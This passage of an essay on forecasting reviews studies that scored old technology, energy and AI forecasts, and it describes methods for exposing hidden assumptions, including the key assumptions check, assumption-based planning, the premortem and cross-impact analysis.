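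Some of these assumptions were published, such as the chip makers' voltages and the energy agency's fixed policies. But critics had to work out for themselves that the agency also left out the feedback between cost and sales.

In most of the cases, someone had pointed out the weakness before the forecast failed. The forecasters are less to blame than this suggests, because people had also warned that chip makers would have to stop shrinking transistors by 2005, and they didn't. A forecaster in 2001 could have read both warnings and would have had to decide which to believe.

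A count of such failures depends on whether it includes beliefs that were never true or only assumptions that stopped being true. Energy use per unit of output had been steady for decades, and voltage had been falling, so those assumptions were true until conditions changed. But the newspaper publishers who thought that subscribers mainly wanted to read were probably wrong from the start. Strictly, a background assumption is something a forecaster expects to stay true. If the term covers everything a forecaster wrongly believed, every failed forecast qualifies and the count is uninformative.

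### Collections of old forecasts

Researchers measure how often forecasts fail by checking old ones. One of the best-known lists is in *The Year 2000*, where Kahn and Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% met this standard, according to Muehlhauser.

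The judges gave their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. They disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit. It is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

The results behind this average also differ greatly between fields. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives Albright's figure as about 80% for computers and communications and less than 50% for other fields. Albright's explanation was that the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967 and continued to fall. Those forecasts also depended on a background assumption, that costs would keep falling, which happened to hold.

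Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, reported a lower figure in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. He surveyed forecasts from magazines, company studies and books, and found that only about 20% were accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. One of his sources was a 1966 forecast by the engineering company TRW, which had consulted 27 leading scientists. Its predictions included a nuclear power plant on the moon by 1980 and robot soldiers doing most of the fighting by 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megamistakes* (1989).

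An earlier article by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson found that fewer than one forecast in four came true, according to Influencer Relations' trade blog post *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. They thought forecasters had fallen for the technology or been carried along by the "spirit of the times", and had neglected basic facts about the market. In the book, Schnaars advised forecasters to ask who the customers were, whether the product improved on what they already had, and whether the benefit was worth the price. For example, a 1972 prediction featuring Goodyear said that moving pavements would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s.

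Schnaars also co-wrote a study of much shorter-range forecasts, with a very different result. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* reports that 80% of the magazine's yearly outlooks correctly predicted an industry's general direction over the coming year. In all five industries examined, the specific forecasts were also more accurate on average than a naive method. Predicting a direction is easier than predicting the size of a new market, and a year leaves little time for background conditions to change.

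### Mullins's 435 forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which a consultancy produced for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, is the most systematic collection of past forecasts. Carie Mullins and her colleagues took 761 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*. Each forecast looked at least ten years ahead and was specific enough to check. The team established what had happened for 435 of them.

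The team counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1980 about 2000, that allows any year from 1994 to 2006. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. Forecasts ten years ahead did no better than those more than twenty years ahead. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18%, while 37% of technology forecasts succeeded.

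Numerical trend analysis had a success rate of 48%, against 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. Mullins concluded that trend analysis beats expert opinion, but her data can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the source document. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study. Half of the successes for numerical trend analysis came from one NASA report on space, and without that report its success rate drops to about 37%, slightly below that of models.

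She also concluded that every method did better than guessing, but the expert forecasts in her test data did not. Their success rate was 17%. Her test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method is better.

She also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. She could calculate this only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. A 1967 forecast that a machine would exist by 2000 was extremely overoptimistic if the machine still doesn't exist, but it has no effect on her average. Of the roughly 270 failures, only about 85 were events that happened at the wrong time. The others had not happened, or the team had no date for them. Forecasters in this collection were therefore probably too optimistic overall.

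### What counts as a success

Kott and Perconti's collection had the highest score of any of these collections. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with four to ten of them judging each one. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

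They counted a technology as available if anyone in any developed country had built a working system and tested it, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. They deliberately left out adoption, because armies often don't buy a weapon until a war makes it necessary. This test is sensible for a research manager, but much easier to pass than a test of whether people bought the product. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and concluded that such forecasts can help managers decide what research to fund.

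*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) reports a much lower score on an economic test, based on the sales of 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the magazine *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to look up. Of the other 33, four had passed $10 billion in yearly sales by about 2015, and 14 were still below $100 million.

| Collection | Forecasts | What counted as success | Share |
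|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Judges thought a good prediction had come true | 45% |
| Schnaars | Technologies and new markets | The forecast proved accurate | About 20% |
| Mullins | 435, on many subjects | The event occurred close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% (average score) |
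| Funk | 33 "breakthroughs" | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests, so averaging these figures would be a mistake. For example, Albright's judges accepted 45% of the inventions listed in *The Year 2000*, while Mullins found that 12 of 32 forecasts from the same book (38%) succeeded, in a selection that also covered population and the economy.

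Whether a forecast counts as a failure also depends on when it is scored. Schnaars counted videotex and the picture telephone as failures, but both later became widely used in another form. Natural language processing, which *Technology Review* chose in 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion when Funk assessed it, and has since become the basis of chatbots. Schnaars was still right to count the picture telephone as a failure for his business readers, because a company that invested in it in the 1960s was too early to profit.

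### Scored forecasts about AI

AI forecasters find out sooner whether they were right, because many of their forecasts are about test scores a year or two ahead. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how AI would do on several tests. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved about 50%.

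The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 89 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear risk. Three years later the institute scored the questions whose answers were known. On average, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

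Surveys of AI researchers are harder to score because they mostly ask about events that have not happened. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. A year later, a larger group of researchers gave the same chance by 2047. The two dates are 13 years apart, so at least one must be off by more than six years. Unusually, the question stated one of its background assumptions, that scientific work would continue without major disruption.

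In all of these misses, forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Lifland and Kokotajlo found the opposite when they graded *AI 2027* for 2025, as events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The direction of the error evidently depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. All of these scores cover short periods and mostly measurable skills, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of how AI will change the economy over decades.

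The scores also don't show why a forecast missed. Someone who gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance may have expected AI spending to level off or believed that language models could not learn to write proofs, and would get the same score either way.

### No direct count of causes

None of these collections records why each forecast failed, so none can show how often an unstated assumption was responsible. Mullins recorded six attributes of every forecast, including its method, subject and time frame, but no cause of failure. Her team also excluded the few forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", which gave a checkable reason.

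Kott and Perconti went further. They changed forecasts that a technology might be available if research made enough progress into plain statements that it would be available. This made scoring simpler, but it removed the condition that would have shown whether an assumption had failed.

Other sources sort failures by cause but don't count them reliably. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, an article from the European Union's security research institute, gives six reasons why past predictions failed and attributes most of the errors to "wrong assumptions". These include treating the present as permanent, extending one trend without considering others, and letting fear or hope influence the forecast. The article supports each with examples, not numbers. *Why Most Tech Predictions Fail in the Same 4 Ways*, a personal blog post, gives numbers for 214 predictions, but only one person sorted them, and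 every failure fits one of four causes, which is a reason for suspicion.

### What can be estimated

Researchers have split the errors in the energy forecasts into parts, which gives a rough idea of how much error a change in background conditions can cause. Dupree and West's figure was too high by a factor of 1.95, and the fall in energy use per unit of output accounts for a factor of 1.56, or about two-thirds of the error on a logarithmic scale, where factors add.

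O'Neill and Desai split the Energy Information Administration's forecast errors by source and found that a wrong trend caused about half of the error up to seven years ahead, and roughly two-thirds to three-quarters at longer range. Background assumptions can explain at most the trend's share, and probably less, because forecasters can also get a trend wrong by misjudging something they did study, such as economic growth.

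The share is probably smaller for new products. Schnaars did not count how often each of his reasons applied, but most concern mistakes about the existing market, such as overestimating demand for a product or ignoring a cheaper alternative already on sale. Only one of the reasons he and Berenson gave, the "spirit of the times", clearly involves expecting current conditions to last.

Changes in background conditions may account for more than half of the error in long-range forecasts of a large total, such as a country's energy use, and for a minority of failed predictions about new products. Both estimates are guesses. The first is based only on American energy, and the second on a reading of why predictions failed, because nobody has counted the reasons.

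### Famous failures and missing successes

The six cases are well known partly because something everyone took for granted changed, which makes a good story, so they are not a random sample. Suppose 65 of 100 forecasts fail, 20 because a background assumption broke and 45 for duller reasons. Broken assumptions then explain 31% of the failures. If writers retell those 20 failures three times as often as the other 45, a reader will read 60 stories of broken assumptions for every 45 others, and will conclude that the share is 57%.

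Collections also tend to leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a serious limitation of their study. An army that fails to foresee an important weapon may be in more danger than one that prepares for a weapon that never arrives. EUISS deliberately leaves out missed events.

Funk is an exception. He found eight technologies with more than $10 billion in sales by 2015 that *Technology Review* had missed, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. Counting the four successes, the magazine had named a third of the twelve large technologies. The true share is probably lower, because Funk didn't try to list every technology it missed.

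Funk's explanation resembles the interactions in the solar and videotex cases. He infers that the experts the editors consulted were mostly university researchers, and the editors' choices often sounded like research fields, such as metabolomics, glycomics and T-rays. The products that sold best depended on rapid improvements in chips and the internet, which made new combinations affordable. Someone who looked at one laboratory subject at a time would have missed them. This explanation is plausible, but Funk applies it to the whole list and did not test it on each item.

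The causes people later give for a failed forecast are uncertain even in well-studied cases. Commentators blamed the picture telephone's slow start on a recession, then on its price. Schnaars thought people didn't want to see each other on the telephone. Once video calls came almost free with computers and mobile phones, people made them often, so price now looks much more important than it did in 1989.

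People who review failed forecasts also have background assumptions. The EUISS article lists machine translation among the failed predictions, on the grounds that computers lack humour and cultural awareness and will always need help from a human translator. Translation software has since improved so much that few people would now list it as a failure.

The hardest problem is that successful forecasts rest on unstated assumptions too. To show that false assumptions cause failure, a researcher needs to know how often assumptions prove false when the forecast is accurate. Landsberg's figure for 1980 was about right, although it was based on steady growth that never happened, and the Energy Information Administration's totals were close because two large errors cancelled out. A study that selected only failed forecasts would miss these cases.

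A better study would list each forecast's assumptions when it is published, check later which ones had broken, and compare the failure rates of forecasts with and without broken assumptions. Some economic forecasters come closest to this, because they write down the oil price and interest rate they expect. None of the collections of technology forecasts includes a list of assumptions.

### Overconfidence, vested interest and chance

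Overconfidence could explain many of the same failures. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected that share to come true. He supports this reading with their description of a further 25 innovations as less likely, at even odds "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities of roughly 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given the innovations on the main list probabilities above 83%, but only about 45% of them came true. Muehlhauser allows that they may have expected success only perhaps two-thirds of the time, but they would still have been overconfident.

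Overconfidence is difficult to separate from unstated assumptions because the assumptions can produce it. Suppose an invention needs fifteen independent conditions to hold, each with a 95% chance. The chance that all of them hold is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A forecaster who considers each condition, finds it almost certain and never multiplies the probabilities will be far too confident. Telling that forecaster to be more humble might lower the estimate, but it wouldn't identify the conditions most likely to fail.

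Forecasters can also have a stake in what they predict. According to Influencer Relations, many of them promote the technology they forecast, and companies keep asking them for forecasts. This would explain why so many predictions of new markets are too high. It explains the solar projections poorly, because the energy agency had no obvious reason to want its figures to be wrong year after year. The missing feedback between cost and sales is enough to produce most of the error, though critics have sometimes suspected the agency of favouring fossil fuels.

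Some forecasts fail because of bad luck. If chance were the main cause, errors would fall on both sides of the outcome, as they roughly do among the dated events in Mullins's collection. Many different assumptions causing errors in opposite directions could also produce that balance. Chance is a poor explanation when a whole group of forecasters misses on the same side. Almost all the forecasts of American energy use in 2000 were too high, and all 2,905 projections of solar costs that Way and colleagues collected were too pessimistic. The solar projections came from related models with similar assumptions about cost, so they amount to far fewer than 2,905 independent mistakes.

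## Methods that list assumptions and attack them

The collections of old forecasts include no lists of assumptions, but intelligence analysts, military planners and project managers make such lists and have procedures for finding the weak assumptions. Psychologists have tested parts of these procedures, mostly on short tasks rather than long-range forecasts.

### The key assumptions check

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes twelve techniques for testing an intelligence judgement. It opens with assumptions that analysts failed to question in time. Before October 1973, for example, analysts thought that Arab states would not attack Israel because those states knew they could not win. The attack led to the oil embargo that upset the American energy forecasts.

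One of the most common of these techniques is the key assumptions check. A group of analysts works through it as follows:

1. They write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. They ask why each premise must be true, and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. They cross out premises that the conclusion doesn't need, and note what events or information would undermine the rest.

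The primer applies the check to the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Investigators were looking for a lone white man with military experience, driving a white van. The primer rates "acting alone" as highly likely but "a white van" as only possible, because witnesses disagreed and the area was full of white vans. The police arrested two black men, one of them a former soldier, in a blue car. A check might have stopped the police from ignoring blue cars, though it would not have told them whom to look for. The CIA chose the example knowing how the case ended, so it illustrates the method but does not test it.

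American intelligence agencies have not systematically measured whether the check makes analysts more accurate. Measuring this would be hard because many intelligence judgements never get a clear outcome, and analysts who choose to run a check may already be more careful. The best evidence comes from a related experiment on how people use an incomplete list.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and each cause into smaller ones. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks in places such as nuclear plants. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for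 all other problems. The students estimated how many of every hundred failures each branch caused.

Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. If they had noticed that these branches were missing, they would have assigned those failures to "all other problems". The correct share in the table is the share that the group with the full tree gave to "other" plus the shares it gave to the missing branches.

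| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Correct share for "other" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

Students who saw the version without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches moved only about 16% of the missing failures into "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about fifteen years' experience, moved about 41%. Slovic and his co-authors call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better but still not enough.

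In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that cars were less likely to fail at all. This result is more worrying for forecasters, because a team that lists five assumptions and finds them all sound may trust its forecast more, even if the list leaves out the assumption that matters.

The students had some excuse for trusting the tree, because the experimenters had drawn it and could reasonably be expected to include the main causes. A team that makes its own list has no such reason to trust it. The experiment therefore applies most directly to people who read somebody else's list, such as a minister who receives a forecast with its "key assumptions" in a box. Richard Heuer thought the lesson applied to analysts too, and taught the experiment in his book for the CIA, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

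### Assumption-based planning

Around 1990 the research institute RAND was helping the US Army to plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends to a most likely future and planning for that. The Soviet empire then collapsed, and no single future looked likely any more. RAND's staff decided to start from the plan instead, and ask what would have to go wrong for it to fail. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

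1. Find the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false. Few organisations write all of theirs down, so the planners read documents, interview people and watch how they work.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. The planners decide how many years the plan must last, then look for plausible events within that time that would make an assumption false. They don't have to think such an event likely.
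3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is becoming more vulnerable.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold or, if its failure would be welcome, to fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure. The planners imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done.

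In his 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renamed important assumptions "load-bearing", a builders' term for walls that hold up a house.

Suppose a couple invites twenty people to dinner in the garden in April. The assumption that it will stay dry is load-bearing, because twenty people don't fit indoors, and vulnerable, because rain is common in April. A good signpost would be a Friday forecast with more than a 50% chance of rain. The couple can't shape the weather, but they can hedge by reserving a tent. They also assume that the guests will come, and they can shape that by sending a reminder.

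Signposts are the part of the method most useful to forecasters because they directly counter assumption drag. The forecaster decides what would count against an assumption before there is any evidence to explain away. If the Census Bureau's staff had agreed in 1960 to stop projecting baby-boom birth rates once fertility was 10% below its 1957 peak, they would have stopped by the mid-1960s instead of the 1970s. The signpost has to be specific. If the staff had agreed only to watch for "a lasting decline", they could have kept treating the decline as a pause.

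There is little evidence that the method produces better plans. Dewar and his co-authors admit that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that even watching a plan for many years would not prove it without a competing plan for comparison. They propose asking whether planners find the method useful, and call it a success because the Army had used it in planning doctrine and personnel. This is a weak test, since the energy modellers at IIASA presumably found their models useful too. A better test would give the method to half of a set of planning teams. Ten years later, it would count the events that upset each plan and how many of them the team had prepared for.

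The method also needs a plan to work on. Dewar and his co-authors say it works best on mature plans, because a tentative plan, or one with no limit on resources, doesn't force the choices that reveal assumptions. Forecasts often have no plan attached. Someone who forecasts energy use in thirty years can hardly say which assumptions are load-bearing without knowing who will build what in response to the forecast.

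### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for teams that are about to start a project. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the usual procedure:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness.
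4. The team members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein wanted the premortem to get round people's reluctance to criticise. McDermott (2023) describes a class in 2022 where, to make a point about how teams behave, he handed out the agenda and asked for comments on the plan. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. In one of Klein's own examples, a military project was writing software to help plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

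Advocates often say that the premortem makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Klein wrote in 2007 that they had found a 30% increase in people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But as Collins points out, the increase was in the number of reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, and the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

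Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them assess it under one of five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

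Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Research on overconfidence has found that people usually are, but this experiment could not show whether the students were, because nobody carried out the plan. Their confidence may have risen afterwards because they had repaired real faults, or because having done some work reassured them. Klein was also testing a method he had invented.

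Gallop and Bischoff ran an experiment in 2016 that comes closer to measuring what forecasters need. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave every team the same project, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem, and each had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes to the plan. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used.

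The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. The project was based on a real case in which some serious risks had gone unnoticed until too late, and the premortem teams were also better at finding those. Given the team size, there can have been only about ten teams per technique, so one or two unusually good teams could have affected the result. Still, this is the best evidence that any of these procedures helps people find what earlier planners missed.

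The premortem mainly helps by getting people to mention problems they would otherwise keep quiet about. In the torpedo experiment and in Klein's laptop example, somebody in the room knew enough to spot the problem. The method probably helps less when everyone believes the same thing.

### Scoring the assumptions inside a model

Large models contain hundreds of assumptions, and many have no clear owner. The Dutch environment agency, PBL, describes how such assumptions enter its outlooks. Analysts start from a scenario for population and the economy and run it through a chain of models from several disciplines. One model's output often doesn't fit the next model's input because the two work at different scales, so someone has to make an assumption to connect them.

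Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, developed a procedure for finding such assumptions and judging how strong they are:

1. Analysts trace the calculation from the first input to the published figure and list the assumptions at every step, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. They rank the assumptions by how much each affects the result.
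3. They give the important ones scores on several questions. Is the assumption plausible? Were there reasonable alternatives? Would other experts have made the same choice? Did a shortage of time or money force it? Could the analyst's own views or interests have influenced it?
4. They look for assumptions that affect the result strongly and score badly.
5. They recalculate with other choices, if possible, and tell readers what they found.

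The three researchers tried the method on two indicators from the Fifth Dutch Environmental Outlook, the length of the growing season and the deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone. The trial showed that analysts could apply the method to real calculations. The researchers wanted to reveal where an analyst's values might have shaped a figure, and they did not test whether the method makes projections more accurate.

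Forecasters should rank assumptions by influence. Keepin did something like it when he varied the inputs to the IIASA energy model. The question about other experts is less helpful to a forecaster because an assumption that the whole field shares will score well. The forecasts of American energy use were wrong largely because the field shared an assumption.

### Trying the methods on the 1972 energy forecast

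Dupree and West's forecast of American energy use in 2000 is a good test case because its result depended heavily on one ratio. The table is a guess at what a competent team would have written down at the time.

| Assumption | Would the team have listed it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The economy keeps growing at its postwar rate | Yes | It grew more slowly |
| Foreign producers keep selling oil | Yes | Arab producers stopped in 1973 |
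| Utilities build the planned nuclear plants | Yes | They cancelled about half of those still planned or under construction in 1979 |
| Energy stays cheap | Probably | The price of oil jumped in 1973 and 1979 |
| Energy use keeps pace with output | Probably as a fact, not an assumption | It fell far behind |
| The law leaves the efficiency of cars and appliances alone | Probably not | Legislators set standards |

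The team would have known about the risks to oil supply. American production had peaked in 1970, imports were rising, and Arab producers had briefly tried an embargo in 1967. The team would have worried about an energy shortage, but few people in 1972 worried that demand for energy would be too low.

The assumption that energy use keeps pace with output caused most of the error. In a key assumptions check, the team might well have listed this assumption and accepted it. If asked why it must be true, someone would have produced a graph of the postwar years like Starr's. A longer graph would have shown that American energy use per unit of output rose until about the First World War, then fell for decades before levelling off. Economists had published these figures by 1960. It is therefore better to ask when an assumption last failed than whether it seems sound.

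Assumption-based planning would probably have done better, because planners only have to identify a plausible event that would break an assumption, even if they don't doubt it. The team could have drawn one from the 1967 oil embargo, but would still have had to see that higher oil prices would change the amount of energy used per dollar of output. It could then have set a signpost at 5% below the 1972 ratio. At a decline of 2% a year, the ratio would have passed that mark in 1975, when Dupree published his revised forecast. Utilities could have hedged by ordering smaller power stations that take less time to build.

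The result of a premortem would have depended on how the leader described the failure. A team in 1972, told only that the forecast had failed, would have imagined blackouts and queues for petrol. If the leader had said, "It is 2000, and the country is using half the energy we predicted," the team would have thought of a depression first. But if the ratio of energy use to economic output had stayed fixed, output would have grown only about 1.2% a year for twenty-eight years, and few American economists would have believed that. Somebody would have had to look for another explanation, and a change in the ratio is the obvious one. However, a leader who gave that instruction would already have taken the possibility of low demand seriously, which is most of what the premortem is meant to achieve.

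Scorers would have rated the ratio plausible and widely accepted, so only its influence on the result would have drawn their attention. Recalculating with a ratio that fell 2% a year would have given about 114 exajoules instead of 201, much closer to the 103 the country used.

### Getting past what the list-makers know

All of these procedures capture only the assumptions that their users think of and consider worth writing down, and the most dangerous assumptions are often those that seem too obvious to mention. Several methods reduce this problem, but none removes it.

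One method is to bring in outsiders. Critics within a discipline seldom attack the beliefs that all its members share, because they need those beliefs to interpret data. Several of the best critics in the earlier cases were outsiders. Lovins was a physicist, and so is titotal, who criticised the *AI 2027* model. But it is hard to know which outsiders to believe, since energy experts who favoured growth and nuclear power thought little of Lovins's work.

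A language model can list a forecast's premises in seconds, without the social pressure that may keep a colleague from questioning them. But it may miss unstated assumptions because it is trained on what people have written, and people rarely write down what they consider obvious. A model trained only on the energy literature of 1971 would have had few examples of anyone questioning the link between energy and output.

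Another remedy is to set up opposed teams. The CIA primer includes a technique called Team A/Team B, in which two groups argue for rival conclusions. In 1976 the agency let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. Team B had criticised the agency for underestimating the Soviet threat, and it forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235. Team B attacked the agency's assumptions well but was much worse at noticing its own. An organiser who wants opposed teams to expose shared assumptions has to choose people who differ on more than the conclusion.

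Forecasters can also use a checklist of past failures. Slovic and his co-authors give one, with examples, for experts who assess risk. Experts forget that a single event can disable systems that are meant to be independent. One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Experts also forget that people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can be higher than before.

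The levee example would have been the most useful item for the energy forecasters of 1972 and the International Energy Agency's solar modellers, who both left out how people would respond to a change in price. A forecaster could apply it by asking what people would do differently if a price doubled or halved.

The fault-tree experiment suggests that a checklist should help, because people took a cause seriously once it was listed. It also suggests that a forecaster who has ticked every item may feel safer than is justified, because a checklist, like a fault tree with missing branches, is incomplete. It contains only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

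The students and mechanics did have a box for "all other problems", but they estimated its share by intuition. A forecasting team could use its own record instead. If ten of its past forecasts failed and it had listed the cause beforehand in only six, it should expect about four in ten failures to come from something not on its current list, and widen its ranges to match. To do that, the team would have to keep and review its old lists of assumptions.

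## Methods that vary several trends together

A team that lists its assumptions or holds a premortem usually considers them one at a time, so it can miss interactions, such as the one between home computers and online services. To examine trends together, some forecasters ask experts how one event would change the chances of another, some write stories, and some run a computer model thousands of times.

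### Cross-impact analysis

The American forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966, first as a game. Kaiser Aluminum gave away thousands of copies as a promotion, according to Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994). Each card named a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they flipped the card to see how it changed the chances of other events. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program.

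Suppose a forecaster in 1982 gives home computers a 50% chance of becoming common by 2000, and online services a 40% chance. If she treats the two as independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Someone then asks how likely online services are if home computers become common, and how likely if they don't. She says 70% and 10%. Her overall figure for online services is still 40% (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), but the chance of both is now 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%.

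| Outcome by 2000 | Treated as independent | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Both become common | 20% | 35% |
| Only home computers | 30% | 15% |
| Only online services | 20% | 5% |
| Neither | 30% | 45% |

Both of her original probabilities were fine, but a company that relied on the first column would think the chance of a mixed outcome was 50%, when it was only 20%.

Her estimates must also be consistent with each other. She gave online services a 40% chance overall, so she can't give them a 90% chance given home computers, because that would make them at least 45% likely. Someone whose estimates conflict has to change one of them. Gordon counts this kind of correction among the main benefits of the exercise.

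For a longer list of events, a computer runs a simulation. It picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the remaining events, and continues until all are settled. It repeats this many times and counts how often each event occurred. An analyst can then treat one event as certain and rerun the simulation. In Gordon's sample study of the chemical industry, treating computer-based chemical research as certain lowers the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 13%.

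That sample study also contains a contradiction. If the use of plastics grows sixfold, the chance of more government intervention rises from 20% to 30%. If government intervention increases, the chance of sixfold growth in plastics falls from 15% to 10%. These answers can't both be right as probabilities for the same period, though they could describe a sequence in which more plastic leads to regulation that then holds plastic back. If intervention is more common in futures with sixfold growth, then sixfold growth must be more common in futures with intervention. The first answer implies that both events happen in 4.5% of futures, and the second implies 2%. Gordon's consistency check accepts both answers because it tests each one only against the starting probabilities.

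The solution is to put dates on the events, and some later versions of the method follow trends through time. Forecasters need those versions whenever a trend provokes responses that slow it, such as the responses to pollution that the early Club of Rome models left out.

The method requires 90 conditional judgements for ten events and 1,560 for forty, and Gordon warns that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high". The matrix covers only pairs, so it misses cases where two events affect a third only if both occur. The method also assumes that people judge conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones, which Gordon called unproved.

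### Scenario planning at Shell

Shell's planners did not assign probabilities to their scenarios. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who founded the practice, insisted that a scenario had to be plausible rather than probable (Wilkinson and Kupers, *Living in the Futures*, 2013). In 1965 the company had introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead. According to Wack (*Scenarios*, 1985), managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Studies of the more distant future suggested that oil would change from a buyers' to a sellers' market, and in 1971 Shell began to experiment with scenarios.

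The first four scenarios varied obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing countries would charge, but Shell's top managers found nothing in them to act on. Wack concluded that planners first had to separate what was uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which a flood is sure to reach Benares, far downstream, within about a week.

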